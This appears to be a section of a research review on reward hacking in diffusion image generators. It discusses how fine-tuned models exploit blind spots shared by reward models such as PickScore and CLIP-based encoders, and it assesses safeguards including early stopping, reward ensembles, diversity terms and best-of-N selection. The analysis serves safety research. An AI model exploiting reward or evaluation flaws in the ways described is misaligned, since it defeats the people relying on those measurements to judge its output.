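Preference models such as PickScore score one image at a time, so a generator that always produced the same excellent picture would get a high average score. These models also tend to share training data or an underlying network such as CLIP, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) therefore tracks simple properties such as brightness, saturation and contrast during ImageReward training. Measuring these properties doesn't require a learned preference model, but it can only detect the symptoms that researchers chose to measure.

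*ReDiF* (2025) describes the shared weakness geometrically. It trains a fast generator to imitate a slower one, with a reward based on the features that image encoders extract. To first order, a change to an image does not affect the reward if it leaves those features the same. The training reward kept rising or stayed at its maximum after the pictures stopped improving, and longer training produced structured artefacts that the reward did not penalise. Adding encoders shrinks the set of changes that do not affect the reward to those that leave every encoder's features the same, and the version with four encoders worked best.

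Results also depend on when training stops. *ReDiF* uses a separate measure of image quality to set the length of training. Ba and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each competing method. In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025), the sample images for DDPO and DRaFT come from the last checkpoint before serious collapse, while those for the paper's own method come from a fixed point after 100 epochs. This choice favors DDPO and DRaFT, but the images do not show the effect of training for too long.

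Tests of ordinary size cannot rule out rare failures. Before the main study, Bhatnagar checked 50 images that both automatic judges had passed, and all 50 were correct. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%. To establish that failures occur less than once in a million images, people would have to inspect about three million without finding one, and the result would apply only to the kinds of prompt they had tested.

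### Whether safeguards are enough without proofs

Developers have a reasonable case for relying on tests. Many failures of image generators are visible at a glance, and a developer who notices a collapse can return to an earlier checkpoint. Diversity terms already recover some of the lost variety, people preferred PG-OT's images to those of the untuned model, and people judged that the public *Flow-GRPO* checkpoint had improved at its task. The theorems often give bounds too loose to use. A simple restriction on training sometimes works well too. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) trains only the choice of starting noise for SDXL-Turbo, a fast generator. After 800 steps on one reward, diversity was almost unchanged and the average scores on two other rewards had not fallen.

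Each of these safeguards depends on a measurement whose flaws training or selection can exploit. Early stopping would not have stopped the CLIP run of Ba and colleagues if the held-out reward model had been ICT. Ensembles reduce the biases of individual rewards but keep those the rewards share, as the combination of HPS and Grounding DINO showed. They may not protect diversity either. One public checkpoint trained on five rewards with DiffusionNFT had a diversity of 0.102 on GenEval prompts, compared with 0.109 after DiffusionNFT training on GenEval alone and 0.302 before tuning. (The five-reward model ran with a different guidance setting, so the comparison is not exact.) Diversity terms protect only the differences that their features represent.

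These safeguards are probably adequate for ordinary aesthetic tuning, where people look at the results and mistakes do little harm. They are much weaker against a rare but serious failure, such as a violent picture in response to a harmless prompt. Best-of-N selection is an exception. It chooses one of N images from the pretrained model, so a flaw can become at most N times as common, however badly the picker judges. With N = 16, a flaw found in one pretrained-model image per million would appear in at most 16 selected images per million. This guarantee requires generating 16 images for every one shown, and on Bhatnagar's position prompts the best of 16 was still much worse than a single image from the tuned model.
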